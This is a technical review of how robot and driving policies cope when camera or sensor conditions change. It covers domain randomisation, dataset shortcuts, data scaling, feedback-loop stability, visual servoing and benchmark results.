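The importance of memory is an old finding in robotics. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) reports that policies with memory coped with more variation in training and transferred better to a real robot. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and Jin, 2021) models a simulator as a set of environments with adjustable physical parameters. It proves that, under mild conditions, a policy trained across the set can do well in the real environment without any real training data. Its theoretical analysis also points to the importance of memory.

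*Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes visual variation, which should leave the agent's behaviour unchanged, from variation in dynamics, to which the agent should adapt. Variation in camera mounting has features of both, because the correct steering angle at a given offset is the same for every mount, but the correct response to a given image depends on the mount. The agent can therefore ignore changes in the colour of the sky but not changes in the angle of the camera.

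### Shortcuts in robot datasets

Training on varied data does not hurt performance if the learner was using a shortcut when an equally good stable feature was available. Where the paint is fresh, for example, the network loses nothing by no longer using the grass verge, because it can use the paint instead. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, found shortcuts of this kind in models trained on Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million robot recordings from many separate projects. They asked three such models, in simulation, to put a spoon on a towel, but all three consistently tried to pick up a Coke, a task that occurs only in a different part of the pool.

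Xing and colleagues divide what a robot observes into factors u that determine the right action, such as the instruction and the object's position, and factors v that don't, such as the background and the camera angle. A policy has learned a shortcut if its action depends on v. This can happen when u and v are correlated in the training data, and pooling separate projects creates such correlations, because each project has its own tasks and its own cameras. For two equally large sub-datasets that share no tasks and no viewpoints, the paper derives

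correlation = 4 / (C + 4)

The correlation here is normalised mutual information, which runs from 0 when the factors are independent to 1 when each determines the other. C is the variety (entropy, in bits) of u plus that of v within each sub-dataset, summed over all sub-datasets. If each sub-dataset has one task and one camera angle, C is 0 and the correlation is 1. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common angles, C is 8 and the correlation falls to a third.

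Despite that fall, the camera angle still reveals with certainty which sub-dataset a picture belongs to, and therefore which four tasks are possible. The angle and the task have one bit of information in common in both cases, but that bit is now a smaller fraction of the total variety. Overlap between the sub-datasets reduces the common information itself, and if both use the same camera angles equally often, the angle carries no information about the task.

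A test with a real robot arm supports this. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0, a large pretrained robot model, on two tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint. They then gave the model the instruction for one task while the camera was at the other task's viewpoint. The model succeeded 20 per cent of the time and often performed the task that had been filmed from that viewpoint in training. Adding recordings of a third task from both viewpoints raised success to 75 per cent and eliminated the wrong-task errors. Generating artificial views of the original recordings, so that each task appeared from both viewpoints, raised success from 20 to 55 per cent.

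More variety can also make matters worse. In one simulated experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own. Success on new combinations of task and viewpoint dropped to zero. With ten viewpoints, the camera angle predicted the task better than it had with two.

### Randomised simulation

A simulator can supply combinations of conditions that would be tedious to film. In domain randomisation, engineers draw the environment parameters at random for each training example or episode. The idea predates deep learning. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review, traces it to the 1990s. Work from 1995 added random noise to simulated sensors and motors and, according to the review, arguably achieved the first transfer of a learned controller from simulation to a real robot.

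*Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017) extended the method to camera images. The task was to locate objects on a table from a single picture. The simulator varied the textures, the number and position of the lights, the clutter, the image noise, and the camera's position, direction and field of view. Many of the textures were plain random colours or gradients, which look nothing like a real table. The height of the simulated table was fixed, however, because the positions had to be determined from one uncalibrated camera.

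On this view, coverage matters more than realism. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) state in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* that every observation that can occur in reality should also be possible in the randomised simulation. In this report's notation, the real θ must lie within the range of the randomised values. Coverage alone doesn't guarantee accuracy, as the halved weight in the camera-mount example shows. A simulator can also vary only the parameters that its designers thought of.

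Jin and colleagues also tested which parameters matter, in more than 10,000 trials on real two-armed robots. Their policies were vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Varying the camera position and table height in simulation helped more than varying backgrounds or lighting. Drawing new parameters for every frame worked better than keeping them constant through an episode. This makes sense for a policy that acts on the current image, since it has no memory and can't exploit a constant θ. For a policy with memory, changing θ at every frame would remove the regularity that it could use.

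*VLK* (2026) reports the opposite ranking for a walking humanoid robot. In simulated tests with varied lighting and camera settings, the robot succeeded in 41 per cent of trials when trained without visual randomisation. Randomising the camera alone raised this to 48 per cent, the lighting alone to 87, and both to 90. The two studies don't really contradict each other, because the benefit of randomising a factor depends on how much that factor varies in the test and how much the task depends on it. A gripper that is two centimetres off misses the object, whereas a walking robot has more room for error. Neither ranking is therefore a good guide to a different robot in a different place.

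A smaller experiment with a real arm, in *AffordSim* (2026), supports Jin and colleagues' finding about position. The best policy put a banana on a plate in 5 of 10 trials when the simulated training data varied background, object position and lighting. It succeeded in only 1 of 10 when just the position stayed fixed, and in 4 of 10 when just the lighting did. During the real trials, the banana's position varied within a 10-centimetre window. Widening the training window from 10 to 20 centimetres raised the number of successes from 3 to 5 in ten trials. A 30-centimetre window gave 4, even with more than twice as many demonstrations, but a difference of one success in ten trials is small.

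In *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025), the success rate under changed camera perspectives rose from 27 to 43 per cent as the number of simulated training environments grew from 100 to 10,000, or roughly 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase. With 10,000 environments, showing each state in 20 visual variants instead of 5 added 10 points. Changes in lighting and clutter seemed to need less data than changes in perspective.

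That comparison adds data along with environments. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Real2Worlds2Real*. Their system uses an AI agent, powered by GPT-6 Astra, to turn photographs or video of a real scene into a simulated copy, and then to produce variations with different objects, layouts and backgrounds. For a cup-stacking task, they spread a fixed total of 1,000 demonstrations over 10 to 1,000 simulated worlds. Success in 100 unseen scenes kept improving as the number of worlds grew, up to an average of one demonstration per world. When they instead added demonstrations in a fixed set of worlds, success rose at first and then levelled off.

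Randomisation can't repair a simulation that gets an essential part of the task wrong. Gu and colleagues took a policy that fitted a gear onto a board with a 43 per cent success rate on the real robot, and refined it in several simulators. One simulator had reconstructed the gears without teeth and spaced the shafts wrongly, and after refinement there the success rate was 40 per cent. After refinement in their own simulator, it was 93 per cent. The comparison used only copies meant to match the real setup, without the variations, so it shows the effect of the simulation's accuracy, not its diversity.

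### More places or more demonstrations

Collecting real data in many places is slower, but every recording has a real feature map. The most detailed measurements come from *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024). In each of 32 places, people used hand-held grippers with cameras to record about 120 demonstrations of the same task with the same object. The researchers trained 21 policies on different subsets of the data and tested each policy 40 times across eight new places. Testers scored the runs without knowing which policy was in control.

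In the main task, a robot arm picks up a bottle, goes through the motions of pouring water into a mug and puts the bottle on a coaster. The highest possible score is 9. Rearranging the published scores by the total number of demonstrations separates the two effects:

| Training environments | About 200 demonstrations in total | About 430 | About 860 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 | – | – |
| 4 | 4.3 | 4.5 | – |
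| 8 | 6.1 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| 16 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 7.9 |
| 32 | 6.6 | 7.2 | 8.7 |

With about 200 demonstrations in total, going from 2 environments to 32 doubles the score, even though each environment then contributes only about seven demonstrations. Quadrupling the demonstrations in 8 environments barely changes the score. In 32 environments, the same increase adds two points, so extra demonstrations help once they are spread over enough environments.

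The results for the second task, placing a computer mouse on a mouse pad, are less consistent. With about 200 demonstrations, the scores for 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 environments are 2.5, 3.3, 2.5, 3.7 and 3.3 out of 6. With four times as many demonstrations, the scores again rise steadily, from 3.6 in 8 environments to 4.7 in 32. Each figure comes from one random choice of environments, which probably explains some of the unevenness.

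The shortfall from a perfect score shrinks roughly as a power of the number of environments. When both the place and the object are new, the fitted curve for the mouse task predicts that reaching 99 per cent of the maximum score would take 1,191 combinations of place and object, far more than the 32 in the data. The curve was fitted to only six points. However, 32 places, each with its own object and 50 demonstrations, were enough for success rates of about 90 per cent on four tasks in new places.

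The researchers built these policies on an image-processing network pretrained on a large general collection of images, then trained it further on the demonstrations. Without the pretraining, the normalised score for pouring fell from 0.90 to 0.03. The 32 places therefore added to a much larger set of visual environments, and the table doesn't show how many places a network would need without pretraining.

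In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) report a similar dependence for a successor to π0 that cleans kitchens and bedrooms. They trained versions on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, each with the same number of distinct samples, and tested them in mock homes that were not in the data. Average performance generally rose with the number of locations. The 104-location version did about as well as a control version whose training data included the test homes. In three real homes outside the training set, the full model performed about as well as it did in the mock homes.

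Yet data from the test homes were not enough on their own. Black and colleagues also trained a version on the test homes without the other training sources, which include different robots, laboratory tasks and images from the web. This version did much worse than the one trained on 104 other locations and all the sources. In the first training phase of the full model, 97.6 per cent of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework.

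Diversity in the training data also helps mainly with the feature that was varied. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), training with a single object in up to 16 scenes raised success in unseen scenes by as much as 36.5 percentage points. The same training initially made the policy worse on unseen objects, and with one of the two training methods the policy never recovered. Training with one or four objects, each in one scene, also hurt performance on unseen objects, and only training with eight improved it.

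It is therefore worth finding out which dimension to extend before sending people out with cameras. *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (2025) proposes a procedure for eight factors, including lighting, camera position, table height and the robot's starting position. For each factor, the researchers measure how performance changes as they add data that vary it, fit a curve, and extrapolate. They then use the remaining data-collection budget to vary the factors with the largest predicted gains. The factor on which the policy does worst may not be among them, because its curve may be flat.

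### Scene, season, weather, time and traffic

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) tested driving policies while changing five factors one, two or three at a time: rural or urban scene, season, weather, day or night, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. They used VISTA, a simulator that builds its scenes from recordings of real drives and updates the view according to the policy's steering. Most policies learned from up to 14 recorded drives on rural roads, on dry summer days, with other cars on the road. A test run counted as a success if the car completed 200 steps, just under seven seconds, without an incident such as leaving the road. Each policy had 100 runs per condition.

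Averaged over the policies, the losses from changing a single factor included:

| Change | Average drop in success |
|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31% |
| Day to night | 31% |
| Summer to spring | 15% |
| Cars to animals | 10% |
| Summer to autumn | 10% |
| Dry to rain | 7% |

Policies trained in other conditions sometimes lost far more: 85 per cent from autumn to spring, and 67 per cent from night to day.

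Nightfall is mostly an observation shift. The change from country to city also changes which states the car visits, because the roads have a different layout.

When several changes were combined, their losses did not simply add up. Switching to an urban scene and from day to night reduced performance by 29 per cent, slightly less than either change alone. Going from spring to summer and from day to night reduced it by 81 per cent. Mallak and Maalouf conclude that season and time of day are an especially harmful combination. But the spring-to-summer loss was measured on a policy trained in spring, and their spring policy, trained on five drives, was weak in general, so the comparison mixes the effect of the combination with the effect of the training data.

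Some individual results suggest that the five factors leave out something important. One of the strongest policies succeeded in 61 per cent of runs in the city on dry summer days, 81 per cent when it was raining, and 85 per cent at night. Rain and darkness are unlikely to make city driving easier. Since the scenes come from real recordings, the streets probably differ between conditions too, and they may affect the success rate more than the weather or light does.

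The choice of network made a larger difference than any single change in the table. Trained on the same 14 drives, a convolutional network succeeded in 40 per cent of runs in changed environments, and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, succeeded in 57 per cent. Adding a pretrained image model in front of the transformer raised success to between 84 and 89 per cent, depending on the model, and success stayed above 85 per cent with three factors changed at once. The driving data still came from one environment, but the pretrained models had processed images from many. Mallak and Maalouf kept these models frozen, but a frozen image model scored zero in the pouring experiment, so pretraining doesn't work equally well everywhere.

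This approach can also be slow. The most accurate combination, which used a model called BLIP-2, took 2.4 seconds to process an image, and a car at 20 metres per second travels nearly 50 metres in that time. The version with a smaller model, DINO, took about 40 milliseconds and succeeded in 84 per cent of runs.

Memory didn't help here. A transformer that processed 16 frames at a time succeeded in 49 per cent of runs, compared with 57 per cent for the single-frame version. The two-feature example suggests one reason, which is that these policies trained in a single environment, so their data contained no examples of how recent frames reveal a change of θ.

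In Mallak and Maalouf's experiments, increasing the training data from 5 summer drives to 14 raised the success rate from 52.4 to 57.2 per cent, a gain of 4.8 percentage points. They report a gain of 11.8 points, but that figure compares 5 drives in spring with 14 in summer, and the other 7 points come from the change of season. With five drives each, training in summer gave a success rate of 52 per cent, in snowy winter 51 and in spring 45.

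They also recommend winter training when only one factor will change, because the winter policy succeeded in 98 per cent of such runs and the summer policy in 65 per cent. The tests were probably not equally hard. Only one environment in their table of training mixes differs from a snowy winter day with cars in a single factor, and it has animals instead of cars. The summer policy's single changes included night and the city.

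The comparison of training mixes used the BLIP-2 policy. Adding summer nights on rural roads to the original rural summer days raised success in the city by day from 61 to 70 per cent, although the new data contained no city streets. Success in the original environment fell from 100 to 98 per cent. Adding a third environment, the city by day, raised success in the rainy city from 79 to 93 per cent but lowered it on snowy rural roads from 99 to 94 per cent.

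## What a changed feature map does inside a feedback loop

For a linear system, a few lines of algebra show what a changed feature map does to the control loop. Let the system and its controller be

x_next = A x + B u

u = −K × estimate

where B describes how the action moves the state and K contains the controller's gains. Suppose that in a new environment, leaving noise aside, the perception map returns

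estimate = G x + b

With perfect perception, G is the identity matrix and b is zero. Substituting the estimate into the first two lines gives

x_next = (A − BKG) x − BKb

G changes the matrix that multiplies the state, which determines whether the state settles. It does if every eigenvalue of A − BKG is smaller than 1 in magnitude. (Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix stretches the state along certain directions.) The offset b has no effect on this. It adds the same push at every step, which moves the resting point from zero to

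x_rest = −(I − A + BKG)⁻¹ BKb

where I is the identity matrix.

The two-feature estimator makes this concrete. Its weights are 1/12 on z₁ and 10/12 on z₂, the feature that depends on θ. Put it in the loop

x_next = 1.1 x + u

u = −0.6 × estimate

Without control, x grows by 10 per cent per step. With the estimator, G = (1 + 10θ)/12, so each step multiplies x by 1.1 − 0.6G = 1.05 − 0.5θ.

| θ | G | Multiplier per step | Behaviour of x | Average squared error on single readings |
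|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.42 | −0.95 | Swings from side to side and slowly settles | 5.9 |
| 1 (training) | 0.92 | 0.55 | Settles quickly | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.95 | Settles slowly | 0.64 |
| 0 | 0.08 | 1.05 | Grows by 5 per cent per step | 0.92 |
| −1 | −0.75 | 1.55 | Grows by 55 per cent per step | 3.14 |

The loop is stable only for θ between 0.1 and 4.1.

### Wrong gain, wrong sign and offset

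The loop is stable for any G from one sixth to 3.5, which is a wide margin. At θ = 0, G is too small, so the controller's corrections are too weak to cancel the natural growth and x doubles about every 14 steps. Above θ = 4.1, G is so large that the controller overreacts, and each swing is bigger than the last. A lens whose focal length is 10 per cent too long would only change the multiplier in the training environment from 0.55 to about 0.5.

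How much gain error a loop tolerates also depends on the system. If the 1.1 were 0.9, x would return to zero by itself, and the loop would be stable for G between about −0.17 and 3.17. That range includes G = 0, where the controller receives no information.

When the sign is wrong, the controller pushes x away from zero. At θ = −1 the state grows by 55 per cent per step, so switching the controller off would be better. Raising the gain K, which would help at θ = 0, makes the growth worse.

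An offset leaves the loop stable but moves its resting point. If the estimate is too high by 0.3 at θ = 1, then x_rest = −0.6 × 0.3 / 0.45 = −0.4. The same offset at θ = 0.2 moves the resting point to −3.6, because the loop barely pulls x back there. A gain error that looks harmless can therefore make an offset shift the resting point nine times as far.

The car with the refitted camera is a milder case. A car with its wheels straight doesn't drift further from the lane centre by itself, so it settles where the estimated offset is zero. If the estimate is wrong by 0.3 metres, the car settles 0.3 metres to one side of the true centre. Engineers usually remove steady errors with an integral term, which keeps increasing the correction while the measured error persists. An integral term doesn't help here because the measured error is already zero.

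The estimator that uses only z₁, with a weight of one half, has G = 0.5 and a multiplier of 0.8 in every environment. This makes it robust, but in the training environment it performs worse than the two-feature estimator. Sensor noise makes x fluctuate around its resting point with a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.04, and an offset of 0.3 in the estimate moves the resting point by −0.9 instead of −0.4. In the vehicle simulations of Al Makdah and colleagues, the trade-off between accuracy and robustness persisted even when they optimised the controller's gain together with the filter's.

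### Lost information

If two states produce the same features, a controller that receives only the current features must take the same action in both. In the linear case, G then maps some direction of the state to zero. If v is such a direction and A multiplies v by 1.1, then A − BKG also multiplies v by 1.1, whatever K is. Earlier features don't help either, because they don't depend on the state's component along v.

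Often the features still contain a little information about every direction. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, studied this by balancing a one-metre pole on a simulated cart. They hid the top of the pole from the camera and used a neural network to estimate the horizontal position of the highest visible point. A controller trained by reinforcement learning used the last 200 estimates, which covered four seconds. When the visible point is near the hinge, tilting the pole hardly moves it, so the controller has to infer the tilt from how the cart and pole move over time.

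Control theory limits how well any controller can do this. Let p be the factor by which a small tilt grows in one time step, about 1.066 for this pole, and let q be a second factor, which depends on the height of the visible point. As long as the pole is nearly upright, the worst-case amplification of sensor noise is at least

(pq − 1) / (q − p)

As the visible point gets lower, q approaches p and the bound rises. When the visible point is at the top of the pole, there is no q and the bound is 1. The table gives the bound for the simulated pole and the share of 100 trials in which the controller balanced the pole for ten seconds.

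| Height of visible point | Lower bound on noise amplification | Success with exact position | Success with depth camera | Success with colour camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 1 | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| 0.9 m | 2.1 | 100% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.8 m | 2.9 | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 0.7 m | 3.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The perception error was about the same at every height, at 0.03 per cent of the range with the depth camera and 0.25 per cent with the colour camera. The colour camera's error was tolerable in most trials at 1.0 metre, but it almost always led to failure at 0.9 metres.

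Xu and colleagues trained a new network and a new controller for each height, so these failures don't come from unfamiliar conditions. Perception error alone can't explain the failure in the last row, because the controller failed at 0.7 metres even with exact positions. Xu and colleagues suggest that harder control problems are also harder to learn.

### Why average error is not enough

In the table for the two-feature estimator, the average squared error is more than six times as large at θ = 4 as at θ = 0, yet the loop is stable at θ = 4 and unstable at θ = 0. The average weights overestimates and underestimates equally, but in this loop a threefold overestimate still produces corrections that bring x back, while a severe underestimate does not. A perception map with lower error on a test set can therefore perform worse in the car.

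This affects how developers should compare models. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) found that two models with identical prediction error on recorded data could differ dramatically in how well they drove. Choosing the recorded data and the error metric carefully could make prediction error match driving performance considerably better.

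Raghavan and Singh (2026), in *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?*, measured how closely state estimators' accuracy on recorded data matched their performance in a feedback loop. A simulated two-wheeled robot followed a curved path using biased wheel sensors and occasional measurements of the distance and direction to known landmarks. Six estimators processed the same recorded drives, and then each supplied the position estimates used to steer the robot. Across 24 sensing conditions, error on the recorded drives had a rank correlation of 0.92 with path-following error. In 19 of the conditions, the estimator that was best on the recordings was also best when steering the robot.

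That relation is strong, but there are some large discrepancies. In normal conditions, adding a learned correction to an estimator that used only the wheel sensors reduced its error on recordings from 1.50 to 0.33 metres. When the robot steered using the estimates, the correction reduced the path error only from 1.05 to 0.91 metres.

The relation also weakened when the offline test differed from normal operation. Raghavan and Singh withheld all landmark measurements for two seconds and compared the estimators by how far they drifted. The rank correlation fell to 0.77, and this test picked the wrong estimator in 18 of the 24 conditions. An estimator that drifts quickly without landmarks can still work well in a robot that sees them regularly.

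### Visual servoing and the interaction matrix

Roboticists studied a version of this problem long before neural networks became common. In visual servoing, a camera guides a robot arm, often from a mount on the arm itself. Chaumette and Hutchinson (2006), in *Visual Servo Control Part I*, describe an image-based form that acts on image features directly. The controller compares the current image coordinates of a few points with their coordinates in a target image, and moves the camera to reduce the difference e. If v is the camera's velocity, then

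rate of change of e = L v

L is the interaction matrix, which describes how camera motion moves the points in the image. The controller needs the reverse, a matrix that converts a desired image motion into a camera motion. It has only an estimate of this matrix, written M here, because L depends on the lens and on each point's distance. With a gain λ, the controller sets v = −λMe, so

rate of change of e = −λ L M e

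Take a camera that slides sideways past a single point. The point's image coordinate changes at a rate of −v/Z, where Z is its distance. If the controller assumes a distance of Z′ instead, the error shrinks at the rate λZ′/Z. Assuming twice the true distance doubles the speed of the approach, and the camera still ends up in the right place. (If the controller updates in discrete steps, a large enough overestimate makes it overshoot, as a large G did above.)

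The error e shrinks from any starting point if LM is positive definite, meaning that eᵀLMe is greater than zero for every nonzero e. This is because the squared length of e changes at a rate of −2λ eᵀLMe. A loop that violates this condition may still converge.

This condition can hold even when a controller's estimates have large errors. Suppose a hovering drone uses a downward-facing camera to stay above a mark, and someone has mounted the camera rotated by 60 degrees. LM is then a rotation by 60 degrees, so every correction points 60 degrees away from the right direction. Any rotation by less than 90 degrees is positive definite, so the drone still spirals in towards the mark. Yet its estimate of its position is wrong by exactly its distance from the mark. If the estimate were always that the drone is above the mark, the error would be the same, but the drone would never correct its position.

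For most image-based systems, this global guarantee is impossible. Four points have eight image coordinates, but a camera can move in only six ways (three directions and three rotations). Some nonzero errors e therefore give Me = 0, and the camera stops if it reaches one of them. Chaumette and Hutchinson show a simulation in which all eight coordinates approach their targets smoothly, but the camera comes to rest far from the intended pose. Using three points doesn't solve the problem, since four different camera poses then produce the same image.

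The remaining condition is local. If ML is positive definite, the camera converges from starting points close enough to the target. Chaumette and Hutchinson call the size of this region of starting points an open question, although they note that it is surprisingly large in practice. *Visual Servoing*, a later handbook chapter by Chaumette, Hutchinson and Corke, still lists the question as open.

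The alternative is position-based servoing, in which software computes the camera's pose and the controller acts on that. A calibration error then affects e itself, so the camera can settle in the wrong place, as with the offset b. In image-based servoing, errors in M affect the path and possibly the stability, but not the final pose, provided the target image is still valid. After the windscreen repair, a lane-keeping car that steers towards its old target image will again settle 0.3 metres off centre, so it needs a new target image from the refitted camera.

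### From pixels to actions

An end-to-end policy has no estimate from which to read off G and b, but a theorem gives an equally simple description of what a new environment does to it. Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, prove it for a benchmark that changes the appearance of a simple video game and leaves its rules alone. Let π(u | z) be the probability that the policy takes action u when it receives the reading z, and let O_θ(z | x) be the probability of the reading z in state x. Averaging over the readings gives

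π_θ(u | x) = Σ π(u | z) O_θ(z | x)

where the sum runs over all possible readings. This is the induced state policy: the probability of each action in each state, once the camera is taken into account. By the theorem, running the pixel policy π in environment θ produces the same distribution of states and actions as running π_θ with direct access to the state. An observation shift is therefore equivalent to running a different state policy in an unchanged world.

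The proof is by induction on time steps. Fix θ and start both systems from the same distribution of states. Suppose their histories up to the current state x have the same distribution. In the system with the camera, the reading depends only on x and fresh noise, and the action depends only on the reading. Given the history, the probability of action u is therefore π_θ(u | x), as in the other system. The next state depends only on x and u, through the same dynamics in both systems. So the histories still have the same distribution one step later, and by induction the whole runs do too. Anything computed from the states and actions, such as average reward, distance travelled or success rate, therefore also has the same distribution in both systems.

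Ignoring noise, the induced policy in the two-feature example is u = −0.55x at θ = 1, u = −0.05x at θ = 0 and u = +0.45x at θ = −1. The controller's code is the same in all three environments, but an observer who saw only x and u would conclude that someone had replaced the controller.

Cherepanov and colleagues state the theorem for policies without memory. If a policy uses earlier readings, its action depends on both the current state and how the system reached it. Two cars at the same offset can steer differently because one passed through glare a second earlier, and no function of x alone describes both. A weaker version still holds, in which the induced policy depends on the whole history of states and actions. The noise also has to be drawn independently at every step. A raindrop that stays on the lens links one reading to the next, so it has to be treated as part of θ or the state.

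The theorem lets an experimenter attribute a loss of performance to perception if only the observations changed. It doesn't apply, for example, when rain changes the observations and also makes the road slippery. It also doesn't predict the size of the loss, because a small change in the induced policy can be harmless in one system and make another unstable.

### How perception error causes state drift

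So far G and b have been constants, but a trained network is reliable mainly for states like those in its training data. Dean and colleagues base their safety guarantees on accurate perception keeping the system near those states, which in turn keeps perception accurate. But perception errors can also move the system away from those states, which can make perception even less accurate.

Suppose a perception map trained on states between −1 and 1 is exact in that range and returns the nearest endpoint, 1 or −1, outside it. In the earlier loop, with x_next = 1.1x + u and u = −0.6 × estimate, a new environment adds a constant offset to the estimate. With an offset of 0.8, x starts at zero and settles at −0.96, which is still within the training range. With an offset of 0.9, x would settle at −1.08 if the map were exact everywhere, but it crosses −1 on the fourth step. The estimate then stays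 at −0.1 however far x falls. The controller pushes x back toward zero by only 0.06 per step, while the system's own dynamics push it away by more than 0.1, so x keeps falling. When x reaches −2, the perception error has risen from 0.9 to 1.9.

The observation shift was the same throughout. The extra error came from state drift, and a slightly larger offset turned a steady error into a runaway one. A test on recorded data would not reveal this if the recordings contained only states between −1 and 1, where the error is always exactly 0.9.

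State drift doesn't require a new environment. Engineers often collect training data while an existing controller holds the system steady, and once the network takes over, its own actions lead to different states. Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, derives the size of this effect for small errors. If Φ is the loop matrix and errors in the network's weights push the state by d at each step, the trajectory shifts by about

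(I − Φ)⁻¹ d

This is the formula for the resting point, with d in place of −BKb. In the two-feature loop, the factor multiplying d is 2.2 at θ = 1 and 20 at θ = 0.2, so an observation shift that weakens the loop also amplifies the drift from every other source. The shift stays bounded if a backup controller keeps Φ stable, as the derivation assumes, although Lippi calls the shift a divergence. Near the best operating point, the loss in performance grows with the square of the shift's size, so small shifts do little harm.

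Drift can also change what the sensors are able to measure. In Raghavan and Singh's simulation, a robot that leaves its path sees the landmarks from different distances and angles, which affects its next position estimate. This may be one reason the learned correction, which was trained on drives by an expert controller, helped so much less in the loop than on recordings. Their experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

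Robot arms that learn from human demonstrations show another form of drift. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, trained simulated arms on demonstrations in which the recorded position of the object was noisy. The policies learned to rely partly on the arm's own position instead, because human demonstrators move the arm towards the object. They gave the noisy reading a weight of

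α = V / (V + s²)

where s² is the variance of the noise and V is the variance of the error when the policy infers the object's position from the arm's. For one type of policy on a task with a can, at a noise level of 12 millimetres, α was 0.25. On recorded states, a constant error of 10 millimetres in the reading would thus move the policy's implied estimate of the can's position by only 2.5 millimetres.

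Once the policy controls the arm, this protection weakens. The wrong reading moves the arm slightly to one side, and the policy then treats the arm's new position as evidence that the can is on that side. If the arm's position matched the previous estimate, the policy's estimate would include 25 per cent of the error at the first decision, 44 per cent by the second and 90 per cent by the eighth. Until the gripper touches the can, the policy receives the same inputs as it would if the can were 10 millimetres from its true position.

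In Malili's experiments, the response to a constant error was larger than α in all 15 policies that passed the preset checks, and 8 of them followed the error fully. Noise that changes from one reading to the next matters less because it partly averages out over several decisions. Policies that gave the reading less weight (a lower α) succeeded less often.

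## Experiments that change only what the sensors see

To measure how much an observation shift changes a policy's performance, an experimenter runs the policy twice with the same task, dynamics and starting state, and changes only the rendering of the scene or the output of the sensor. If the policy has no memory, any difference in the results must come from perception, by the induced-policy theorem. The driving tests of Mallak and Maalouf do not meet this standard, because the streets probably changed along with the weather.

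The policy must also be competent before the change, since a policy that fails in both runs shows no loss. Many robot policies use random numbers to generate their actions, so two runs can differ even if nothing has changed. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked this in *RoboCasa-Shift* and found that the sequence of actions repeated only if both runs began with the same random seed.

### A platform game with 34 visual changes

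The benchmark of Cherepanov and colleagues is a side-scrolling platform game in which an agent runs to the right and jumps over obstacles. At each step, the agent receives a single 128-by-128-pixel colour image. It is rewarded for covering new ground and penalised for jumping, standing still and using time. A run ends when the time is up and counts as a success if the agent has covered a distance of 490. A near-perfect run covers about 500.

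Cherepanov and colleagues trained a standard convolutional network by reinforcement learning in one visual configuration, then tested it in another that differed in one rendering parameter. They did this for 34 pairs of configurations, with ten training runs per pair.

| What changed | Pairs | Success before | Success after | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image filters | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 431 | 381 |
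| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 426 | 338 |
| Colour of the layout | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 452 | 434 |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 463 | 323 |
| Distracting figures | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 413 | 397 |
| Agent's appearance | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 397 | 387 |

Under image filters the agent still covers 88 per cent of its former distance, but it hardly ever succeeds, because the success threshold of 490 is only about 2 per cent below the best possible distance. When the filter removed all colour from the picture, the average distance fell from 499 to 436 and the success rate from 1.00 to 0.02.

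Running to the right takes little vision, but timing a jump requires knowing where the agent is relative to the next obstacle. A reflex policy that ignores the picture and always holds down "right" and "jump" succeeds in 59 per cent of runs, far more often than the trained policy does with filters. But the trained policy earns more reward, averaging −652 even with filters, while the reflex policy scores about −5,000, which is worse than pressing buttons at random. The trained policy had learned to jump sparingly, which requires good timing. Cherepanov and colleagues therefore recommend reading the success rate together with the reward.

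How far success fell had little to do with how much information the change destroyed. Rotating every hue by 180 degrees keeps different colours different, so the rotation is largely reversible, yet it lowered success from 0.86 to 0.01. Pixelating the image by a factor of three, which does destroy detail, lowered success only from 0.67 to 0.44. Distracting figures lowered success mainly when they resembled something relevant. Adding animated skeletons to the scene left success almost unchanged when the agent was itself a skeleton (0.70 before and 0.69 after), but adding seven shapes identical to the agent cut it from 0.75 to 0.06.

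### Varied backgrounds and altered training images

The average for backgrounds combines two very different groups of results. Agents trained on plain black succeeded in at most 7 per cent of runs on any other background, including plain purple, random noise and photographs. Agents trained on red, green and blue fell from 0.80 to 0.65 on purple, lime and indigo, where the agents trained on black scored 0.01. Agents trained on three photographs did no worse on a new one.

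Training on a single photograph was enough for a success rate of 0.85 on another photograph, so the number of backgrounds can't be the whole explanation. On a black background, a network can find the agent and the obstacles by detecting anything that isn't black. A photograph contains many colours and edges, which probably rules out this shortcut. The variety also doesn't seem to have reduced success in the training configuration. With a skeleton as the agent, the success rate there was 0.97 with three photographs and 0.95 with plain black.

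Altering the training images helped less. Cherepanov and colleagues covered random patches of the training images with colour on eight of the hardest pairs. This improved results on seven, but large losses remained. Success with the seven lookalike shapes rose from 0.06 to 0.34, and success with rotated hues only from 0.01 to 0.03. Agents trained on cropped or shifted images failed to learn the game at all. The researchers suggest that cropping and shifting disturb the screen positions the agent needs to judge its jumps. The car with a randomly mounted camera had the same difficulty.

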